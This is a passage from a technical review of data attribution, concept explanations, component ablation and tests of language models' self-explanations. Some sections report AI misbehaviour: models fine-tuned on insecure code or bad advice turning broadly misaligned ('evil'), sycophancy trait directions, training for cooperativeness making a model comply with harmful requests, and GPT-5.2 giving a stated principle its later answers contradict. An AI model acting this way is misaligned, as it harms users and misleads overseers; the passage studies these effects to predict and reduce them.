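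The choice of mixtures depends on the goal. One of their two algorithms, MAGE, tries to make the total squared error in the influences as small as possible, so it concentrates on the queries with the largest influences. The other, SPELL, tries to give every query equal importance. With 50 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE reconstructed the influences much more accurately (a relative error of 0.49, against 0.84 for SPELL), yet SPELL was better at predicting the results of retraining. These are the LDS values for SPELL and for MAGIC, which needs one replay for each of the 500 queries:

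| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fifth of the replays gives about half of the full score. This is better than the other methods Chen and colleagues tried with the same number of replays, including random mixtures, but it loses the near-perfect accuracy that made MAGIC attractive. It also doesn't reduce the compute needed for the first replay, and for a very large model even one replay may take too much.

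### Training a language model from scratch

The ResNet-9 run had only about 600 steps, and the language models in these tests were already mostly trained. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (November 2026) tried MAGIC on small language models that they trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The models learned to multiply and then add, and were tested on adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

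Over the full run of a model with 86 million parameters, almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies its size by more than $10^{50}$, which is too large for the usual computer number format. Limiting the metagradient's size at each step made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

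Shorter stretches worked much better. They continued training a 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed only those steps. When they removed 1% of the text and retrained, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one set of runs with the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also mattered, so no single limit on the number of steps applies to every setup. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which analyses related methods but not MAGIC, identifies the learning rate and the length of the training path as the two factors that govern this kind of error.

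Even the accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training method, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one (at most 0.09). So even a perfect account of which documents mattered in one model may be useless for choosing the next model's data.

Patterns across whole types of text were more stable. Worked examples and simple sums were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training text overall. Their effects largely cancelled out, and the average score of a type could change sign from one stretch of training to the next. Yet after all the worked examples were deleted and the model was retrained for much longer, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when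 the same number of random blocks were deleted. Adding up the scores would not have revealed this dependence. The model may have depended partly on the layout of the worked examples rather than their arithmetic, because only they had the same format as the test.

### Tracing an invented fact

When retraining takes too much compute, a common substitute test is fact tracing, where a method must find the training documents that state a fact the model can reproduce. This is hard to score with real facts, since nobody knows every training document that says, for example, that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.

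Yu, Wang and colleagues got around this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) by inventing the facts. Their benchmark, CATT, contains made-up functions that always return the same value, and made-up rules such as one that sends stalled vehicles to a particular queue. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents that teach these facts, then asked about them in wording the documents never use. If $N$ documents teach a fact, the score is the share of them that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents.

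TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one per function, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when there were 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and most other gradient methods did badly throughout. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by shared words without using the model, did well in all these tests. The invented names made its task easier, but its success shows that the text contained enough information to identify the right documents.

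Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two standard choices. The first is averaging. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a document's score is usually the average over all its tokens. Suppose that one token in a 100-token document states the answer and scores 5, while each of the others has a random score that is typically about 1 above or below zero. The important token adds only 0.05 to the average, and the other 99 typically shift it by about 0.1 in either direction. (The numbers are invented.)

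The other choice is the loss. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$. Its gradient is related to the gradient of the negative log-odds by

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient of that token's loss to a hundredth. A model that has learned a fact well is likely to be confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens contribute little to the cross-entropy gradient. The same factor appears at the end of TRAK's formula.

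The fix is to use log-odds gradients and average only the highest-scoring tokens, for instance the top ten. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test of the simplest method, which multiplies the gradients of the query and the document, the share started at 0.01. Selecting tokens alone raised it to 0.30, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. However, the best number of tokens varies with the task, and it is harder to choose outside a benchmark, where the correct documents aren't known.

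### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A document can state a fact without making any difference to the model's answer. If 50 documents teach the same function, the model would probably still answer correctly after we removed any one of them (overdetermination). A score near zero for each document could then correctly predict the effect of removing it, but CATT counts that score as a failure to find the source. The factor $1-p$ is also appropriate if the question is about slightly reducing one document's weight, because a text that the model already predicts well has little effect on its parameters.

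Yu and colleagues also tested the repair by retraining. On another collection of facts, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest and measured how much the retrained model's accuracy fell. For the largest removals, changing the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The repaired scores are evidently better at finding groups of documents that the answers depend on. However, this tests only selection, since none of the methods had to predict how large the drop would be.

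The best method for finding text that states a fact is not always the best for finding text that influences a model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared BM25 with TrackStar, a gradient method it introduced, on an eight-billion-parameter language model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to answer correctly. Many of the passages that help the model never mention the fact, but reinforce its general expectations about a type of question or expose it to a common name. The two kinds of passage overlapped more for larger models and for models trained on more text, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's largest models.

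The choice of method therefore depends on the goal. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a passage that states it, and a search engine may be enough to find one. A developer who wants the model to stop repeating a falsehood needs to know which training data to remove, because deleting the passages that state the falsehood may leave other data that supports it.

### What is known about pretraining

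Most of the good results so far come from fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on selected examples. But a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the much longer earlier stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions computed on the finished model can't separate the effects of the two stages.

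Chang and colleagues showed that gradient methods can at least search a full pretraining collection. TrackStar scored all 365 million passages in theirs, a total of 160 billion tokens. They also tested TRAK on a measure that equals 1 if a correct passage always comes first. Its score fell from 0.401 with only 300 wrong candidates per question to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences. We may therefore learn little about pretraining from results on small collections.

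One experiment measured influence without retraining by giving the finished model one more training step on a single passage and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. This is a real intervention, but it measures the effect of training on the passage once more at the end. Leaving the passage out of training from the beginning could have a different effect, especially if the model learned the fact early and has seen it many times since.

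Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), a position paper that reports no new experiments. They separate the effects of removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture, and argue that an estimate of one does not justify a claim about another. They also warn against simply adding more of whatever was influential in the past. Text that helped a model learn addition may be redundant once the model has learned it, while harder text that was useless at first may become valuable.

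Document scores can mislead, as Coalson and colleagues found when they used EK-FAC to identify the pretraining documents behind toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. The dilution that Yu and colleagues found in fine-tuning thus seems to be a problem in pretraining too.

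Metagradients have also helped to choose pretraining data. In a competition to select image–caption pairs for training a small version of CLIP, Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly computed a metagradient, adjusted the selection and retrained the model. Their gain over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's gain over random selection. But this method needs many training runs, which is practical only because the model is small.

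Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find a general property of useful text, such as a certain kind of worked example, and then selecting new data by that property without computing further scores. Results from Lee and colleagues, who include Matlin, offer some support, since types of text behaved consistently across runs and individual blocks did not. It is unknown whether the benefit would justify the computation used for attribution, which could instead go to more training. Classifiers that need little computation can also select good data. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules found through attribution don't beat such classifiers on new text when both use the same total computation.

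## What concept scores and data attribution have in common

The types of text that Matlin and colleagues want to find are concepts, meaning properties that people can name, so data attribution and concept explanations overlap. They also share much of their mathematics. Most of the methods described so far predict either by computing a slope or by removing parts at random and fitting a weighted sum to the results.

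### Slopes and fitted sums

The methods that compute slopes all use the approximation from the grey-square example, but they vary different quantities. The ordinary gradient is the slope with respect to a photo's pixels. TCAV counts the signs of slopes along a CAV in one layer's activations. The influence function is the slope with respect to a training example's weight.

LIME turns random patches of a photo grey, a datamodel leaves out random training examples, and component attribution switches off random parts of the network. Each then looks for the best-fitting sum,

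$$f(m)\approx\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i m_i ,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is in place and 0 if it is missing.

The two approaches can disagree about the same model. Suppose an output equals $m_1m_2$, where each $m_i$ is 1 if a part (a patch, filter or training example) is present and 0 if it is absent. When both parts are present, the slope for each is 1. The least-squares linear fit over the four possible combinations is $-0.25+0.5m_1+0.5m_2$, which gives each part a weight of 0.5.

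| Parts in place | Actual output | Predicted from the slope | Predicted by the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only one | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

The slope predicts the effect of removing one part exactly but is badly wrong about removing both. The fitted sum is off by 0.25 every time, but its average squared error over the four combinations is only a quarter of the slope's. So the slope is better here for predicting single removals, while the fitted sum is better for random ones.

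Here is how the main methods compare:

| Method | What changes | How it predicts | How researchers usually check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pixels or words | Slope at the input | Edit the input and run the model |
| TCAV | Activations, along a CAV | Share of a class's inputs with a positive slope | Compare with CAVs from random photos |
| Influence function | Weights of training examples | Slope at the full training set | Retrain, or compute the PBRF |
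| LIME | Patches or words | Sum fitted to random removals | Measure the fit on altered inputs |
| Datamodel | Training examples | Sum fitted to random removals | Retrain on new subsets |
| Component attribution | Filters or other components | Sum fitted to random removals | Switch off new sets of components |

The division is not strict. TRAK, for example, uses gradients to approximate what a datamodel learns from retraining.

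Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used one fitting procedure for the words or image patches in an input, the training photos in CIFAR-10, and a language model's attention heads, which are components that pass information from one word to another. To explain a model's output for a film review, they hid random sets of words and recorded the new output each time. The predictions of a weighted sum soon stopped improving as they added more runs, because it can't represent the effects of words that matter only in combination. They got predictions roughly 15% to 25% more accurate by fitting decision trees, which can represent combinations, and then extracting the most important combinations. They also cite an earlier test in which SHAP scores predicted the outputs less accurately than always guessing the average, which is further evidence against using those scores to predict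 the effect of edits.

The trees work without searching every combination because the important combinations tend to be nested. When three words matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in over 80% of the cases they examined, on one text task and one task with images and captions.

### The case for one theory of attribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should study feature, component and data attribution together. They find that all three fields use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They note that LIME and datamodels are also perturbation methods, since both are fitted to the results of random changes.

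Zhang and colleagues' best argument is that good ideas have already moved between the fields, or arisen in them independently. Researchers use Shapley values, for example, to score pixels, training examples and neurons. Averaging also helps in more than one field. One method averages a photo's gradients over noisy copies of the photo, and TRAK averages its scores over several networks. Gaps in the table of methods therefore suggest new research. For instance, second derivatives are common in data attribution and have been tried for input features, but Zhang and colleagues list no method that uses them for components.

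The methods share tools but do not yet share a theory. The strongest theoretical result that Zhang and colleagues cite covers only input features. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function around an input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs count and in how they measure error. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to data and components. For data, they propose that the methods approximate the network's parameters as a function of the training set. Ilyas and Engstrom's definition, in which the methods approximate one measured output, seems to fit better, because a datamodel never predicts the parameters.

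Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that the fields have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Each field has its own purposes and its own alternative methods to compare against. Someone choosing training data, for example, will want to compare data attribution with other ways of choosing data, not with heatmaps of pixels. This is a fair point about priorities, but it isn't evidence against the mathematical similarities.

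### Where concepts fit

The table by Zhang and colleagues doesn't include TCAV. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, provide the missing connection by treating concepts as features. They write a photo's activations as a sum of concept directions,

$$a\approx\sum_i u_i v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the photo. Any method that scores pixels can then score these amounts instead. The plain gradient with respect to $u_i$ turns out to be TCAV's directional derivative. Fel and colleagues derived seven further concept scores in the same way, from methods such as Integrated Gradients.

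TCAV has a weakness as a way to predict the effect of removing a concept, because the slope doesn't measure how much of the concept is present. At the last layer before the output, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing concept $i$ lowers it by the amount present, $u_i$, times the slope. Suppose a photo contains 3 units of stripes with a slope of 0.5, and 0.2 units of grass with a slope of 2. Removing the stripes lowers the logit by 1.5 and removing the grass lowers it by only 0.4, even though grass has the higher slope.

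Fel and colleagues prove that four methods, including Integrated Gradients, give the best possible ranking at this layer. Their test removes concepts from the network in order of importance, by setting each $u_i$ to zero and running what remains. This intervenes inside the network but leaves the stripes in the photo, so the test can't show whether the direction called "stripes" changes when the stripes do.

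Researchers usually test data attribution scores more strictly than concept scores. *Concept-TRAK* describes the LDS, which requires retraining, as the most widely used benchmark for data attribution. Researchers have seldom compared TCAV scores with the effect of changing an input, though CEBaB and the melanoma study by Rahman and colleagues did. Yet Schnoor and colleagues observe that people increasingly report TCAV scores in high-stakes or regulated settings.

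The difference exists because someone has to define the edit that changes a concept. Computing power doesn't explain it, since running an edited photo takes far less of it than retraining a network. Training examples are separate items, and leaving one out means much the same thing to everybody, but a concept exists for TCAV only once a user has chosen example photos. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can ask about concepts that nobody thought of when the network was trained. But two users can also choose different photos, get different directions and call both of them "stripes".

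Fel and colleagues let an algorithm find the directions in a class's own photos, so nobody has to choose examples, but a person still has to look at the results and name them. For the "lemon" class, the researchers named one direction after the texture of the peel and another "pile of round, yellow objects". Whether the network responds to roundness, yellowness or piles is a counterfactual question, so we can't settle it by naming the direction, even if the name sounds reasonable.

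### Switching off parts of the network

A network's components fall between concepts and training data. Like training examples, they are separate items that one can remove without arguing over definitions, although someone has to choose whether filters, layers or single weights count as components. Like photos, they take little computation to change. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR ("component attribution via regression"), fits a sum to 100,000 random ablations of a ResNet-50.

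COAR estimates its scores with the same regression as a datamodel, but without the penalty on large weights. It predicts the margin from which components were left on, whereas a datamodel predicts it from which training photos were included. The same set of ablations can be used for many photos.

Shah and colleagues tested the sums on new random sets of components. They also tried a vision transformer with 82,944 components. With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters switched off, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65. The best alternative method, which switches off one filter at a time and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. This is probably because 5% of the filters is more than 1,100, and removing one filter may have quite a different effect when so many others are missing than when the network is intact. Two methods based on Integrated Gradients did poorly in all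 the tests.

COAR's predictions also stayed correlated with the actual effects when more filters were switched off than in the ablations it learned from. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, COAR learned from ablations of 10% of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 on new sets of that size and 0.68 when 15% were switched off. Like the LDS, this correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted changes were the right size.

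Shah and colleagues then used the scores to edit networks. They choose some target photos and some reference photos, compare each filter's average score on the two groups, and switch off the filters that differ most in the desired direction. This is a chosen removal, unlike the random ones used to fit the sum. Some of the results are striking:

- A ResNet-50 mistook a ballpoint pen for a keyboard. Switching off three filters corrected the answer.
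- Switching off eight filters lowered the accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, with no significant effect on other classes.
- On a set of bird photos where the network did badly on an under-represented group, switching off 210 filters raised its accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83%.

Switching off 26 filters in a network for photos of faces raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47% to 85% but lowered accuracy over the whole test set by 5%.

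One experiment comes close to a concept explanation. The researchers added a blue square to half of the aeroplane photos in a training set, so the network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Adding the square to test photos cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers used COAR to identify 25 filters from ten pairs of photos, with and without the square. Switching off these filters raised accuracy on photos with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary photos by no more than one percentage point.

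Here, the pairs of photos both define the concept and supply the changed inputs for checking the result. TCAV has neither the pairs nor the changed inputs unless someone makes them. The experiment shows that the square can't mislead the network without the 25 filters, but it doesn't show that the filters represent blue squares. They may also do other things that the test photos didn't require.

### The concept as the thing measured

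TCAV treats a concept as the thing changed and measures the logit, but one can also change the training data and measure the concept. If $v$ is a concept's direction, then $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly input $x$ activates it, and this number can replace the loss or logit in any data attribution method. One can then ask, for example, which training examples made the network respond to stripes. Answering this doesn't require images of zebras without stripes, but it does require finding the direction for stripes first.

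Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used TRAK to trace learned concepts to training data and checked the results by retraining. They attached a linear classifier for "snakes" to a hidden layer of an image network and ranked the training photos by their influence on the classifier's output. They then removed the 10,000 highest-ranked photos, about 8% of the training set, and trained new networks on the rest. New classifiers attached to these networks recognised snakes as accurately as before. The result was the same for a second concept, a change from fine detail to a smooth area.

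Konz and colleagues conclude that a network learns a concept from many examples rather than a few special ones. That would be a case of overdetermination, and it fits the finding that most of the concept's examples had similar scores. But the test was easy to pass, because they trained the new classifiers on the original snake photos, including any they had removed from the network's training set. The result shows that the activations still separate snakes from other things. A network can carry that information without using it, so its own answers might have changed more than the test suggests.

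*Concept-TRAK* does something similar for diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Suppose a company wants to know which training images a model learned to draw Pikachu from. If the model generates a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary attribution tends to find other pencil drawings. Concept-TRAK therefore measures how the word "Pikachu" changes the model's output, and looks for training images that push the model in the same direction.

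In one test, the researchers trained a model on coloured shapes that included no red triangles, then prompted it to generate one. On average, 8 of the 10 training images that Concept-TRAK ranked highest for "triangle" showed triangles, and 9 of the 10 it ranked highest for "red" were red. Two older methods can only rank training images for the generated picture as a whole, and their top-ranked images all showed triangles, none of them red.

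The researchers did not retrain the models without the images that Concept-TRAK found, because they judged that this would take too much computation for text-to-image models. Training even a minimal one takes about eight days on one GPU, and the LDS requires dozens of trained models. The scores therefore show that the method finds images containing the concept, but not that the model would have failed to learn the concept without them.

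The same substitution works for components. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes a concept direction as the target and traces which internal parts of a language model contribute to it.

### Predicting a trait before fine-tuning

Language models have directions for character traits as well as visible things. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. These directions seem fairly durable. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), they form early in pretraining, and adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still brings out the trait.

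A trait direction can also serve to predict what fine-tuning will do. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, let $y'$ be the answer the model gives before fine-tuning. The projection difference is

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

The projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along the trait direction than the model's own answer. If a cruel training answer has a projection of 2.5 and the model's own answer has a projection of 0.5 (again, the numbers are invented), the difference is 2, and training on the example should push the model towards cruelty. If the model's own answer is already at 2.4, the difference is only 0.1, and training on the example should change the trait little. Averaging the differences over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole dataset without any training.

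Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect this measure with influence functions. They start from the influence formula and replace the query gradient $q$ with the gradient of the concept's activation:

$$-\frac1n\,\big(\nabla_\theta\,[v\cdot a(x)]\big)^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

They call this Concept Influence. (The minus sign and the factor $1/n$ follow the earlier formula for influence.) They derive the projection difference from it by making three simplifications. They treat the resistance as equal in every direction, which removes the Hessian. They assume that training on one text shifts the activations for another text in the same way. And they replace the training gradient with the difference between the activations for the two answers. The final formula doesn't include the test prompt, so the measure can't account for how training on one subject affects behaviour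 on another.

Kowal and colleagues checked all these scores by retraining. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad examples were harmful medical advice in one dataset and faulty maths solutions in another. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or the lowest, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate its answers for "evil". The ratings are a useful independent check because they depend on the model's answers, not its activations.

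Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the ratings, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on everything gave an evil rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selection of the most influential examples gave a rating about ten times as high. The projection difference did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but it was less reliable than ordinary influence functions on the faulty maths. One would expect this kind of failure from a formula that doesn't include the test prompt.

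The projection difference is much faster, however. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. A still simpler version that ignores the model's own answer took 57 seconds. It also did best at picking the safest examples from a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the safest 5% scored the same on following instructions as one trained on everything, and its evil rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Both ratings are very low, so this is weaker evidence than the results on the artificial datasets.

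These experiments test whether a method ranks examples usefully, but none compares the predicted change in the rating with the actual change. The benefit of removing data can also be small. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence and retraining lowered this to 40%.

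A more basic difficulty is that the data don't fully determine what fine-tuning does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two runs that started from the same weights and used the same insecure code. The model's activations moved towards a misaligned persona in the run that trained a small set of added weights, but not in the run that trained all the weights. The projection difference depends only on the original model and the data, so it gives the same forecast for both runs.

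Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied how far such side effects are predictable at all. They trained three language models to show one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured what happened to the others. Some side effects were unwelcome. Training a model to be cooperative, for example, made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. They did not test the projection difference, but they compared several other forecasts with the measured side effects of fine-tuning on example answers:

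| Forecast | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Asking Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the effects | About 0.35 |

The most accurate forecast came from carrying out the intervention on a different model, but this worked only when the training method was the same. When Hunter and colleagues rewarded a model for showing a trait, instead of training it on example answers, the side effects had a correlation of 0.42 with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

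## Testing explanations in words by the predictions they allow

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. To test such an explanation, someone can read it, predict what the model would do with a different input, and then run the model on that input. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer make these predictions. The test relies on predictions because an explanation in words isn't a number that we can compare directly with the result of an intervention.

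### Eagles and penguins

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to free-form explanations. In its example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves, even though the new answer is correct.

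In their test, a language model writes several new questions that the explanation seems to settle. An observer reads the explanation and infers how the original model would answer each one, or sets the question aside if the explanation doesn't imply an answer. Let $C$ be the questions that remain, $h(x')$ the observer's inference for question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is the share of correct inferences:

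$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf 1\big[h(x')=f(x')\big].$$

A precise explanation may still settle only a few very similar questions, so the researchers also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C$. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" settles a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But it then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

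People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no relation to precision, with a rank correlation of 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. These models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they sound.

We cannot tell how much an explanation helps from a precision of 80% alone. We also need to know how well the observer predicts without the explanation. An observer who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and one who knew only the original answer might do much better.

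### Explanations of yes-or-no decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. An observer predicts the model's answer to a changed input twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

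where $A$ is the observer's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has provided 9 of the 30 points that were available, so the gain is 30%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to compare models' own rationales with feature attributions put into words.

Most of the decisions were based on tables of data about people. For example, a model decided from a patient's age, symptoms and test results whether the patient had heart disease. The changed input was usually another real patient who differed in at most two of these features. The study used five language models as observers and tested 7,000 pairs of inputs.

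Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

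In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Some errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of self-explanations for overlooking this. But this randomness explains only part of the shortfall. For one model with a gain of 36%, Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%.

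### Finding the cause of a strange answer

Requests to chatbots are much less orderly than tables of patients. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user requests and investigated its causes. Their system, CHIVE ("counterfactual hypothesis investigation via edits"), works as follows:

1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
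2. A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out a surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. An agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

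One user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. But Gemma treated `max` as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left the calculation alone, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

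| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Parameters renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

Names that sound like limits evidently mislead the model, even when a comment explains what the parameters do. This explanation identifies what mattered in the prompt, but it doesn't describe the computation inside the network or the training data that led to the error.

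Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits and don't assume that the agent's written explanations are correct, because an agent can miss a cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between, so that chance differences between samples are unlikely to decide the label.

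The claim about renaming the parameters `a` and `b` is true, since the error rate fell by 83 points. A claim that removing the rest of the script would matter is false, since the rate changed by only about 6 points. False claims like this are hard to dismiss because the agent thought each edit was worth testing.

### Three tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to test whether interpretability tools help an observer predict a model's behaviour. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

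- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at a chosen point in the text in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including those for two other observers:

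| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model under study either. Allowing more calls made no difference, nor did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

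Opus changed its answer on 8% to 16% of the claims when given a tool, depending on the tool and whether the claim was true. With the natural-language autoencoder, more than 80% of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

The tools' output usually covered both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never the causal link between them. The descriptions that Opus requested from the natural-language autoencoder included this link for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma. They contained weaker clues more often, but adding these clues to the prediction made from the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001.

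Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

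Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would also have to examine the network's weights or trace how its components interact. Activations may contain the information, but current tools may fail to extract it. The observers may also need better instructions for using the tools. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons is right.

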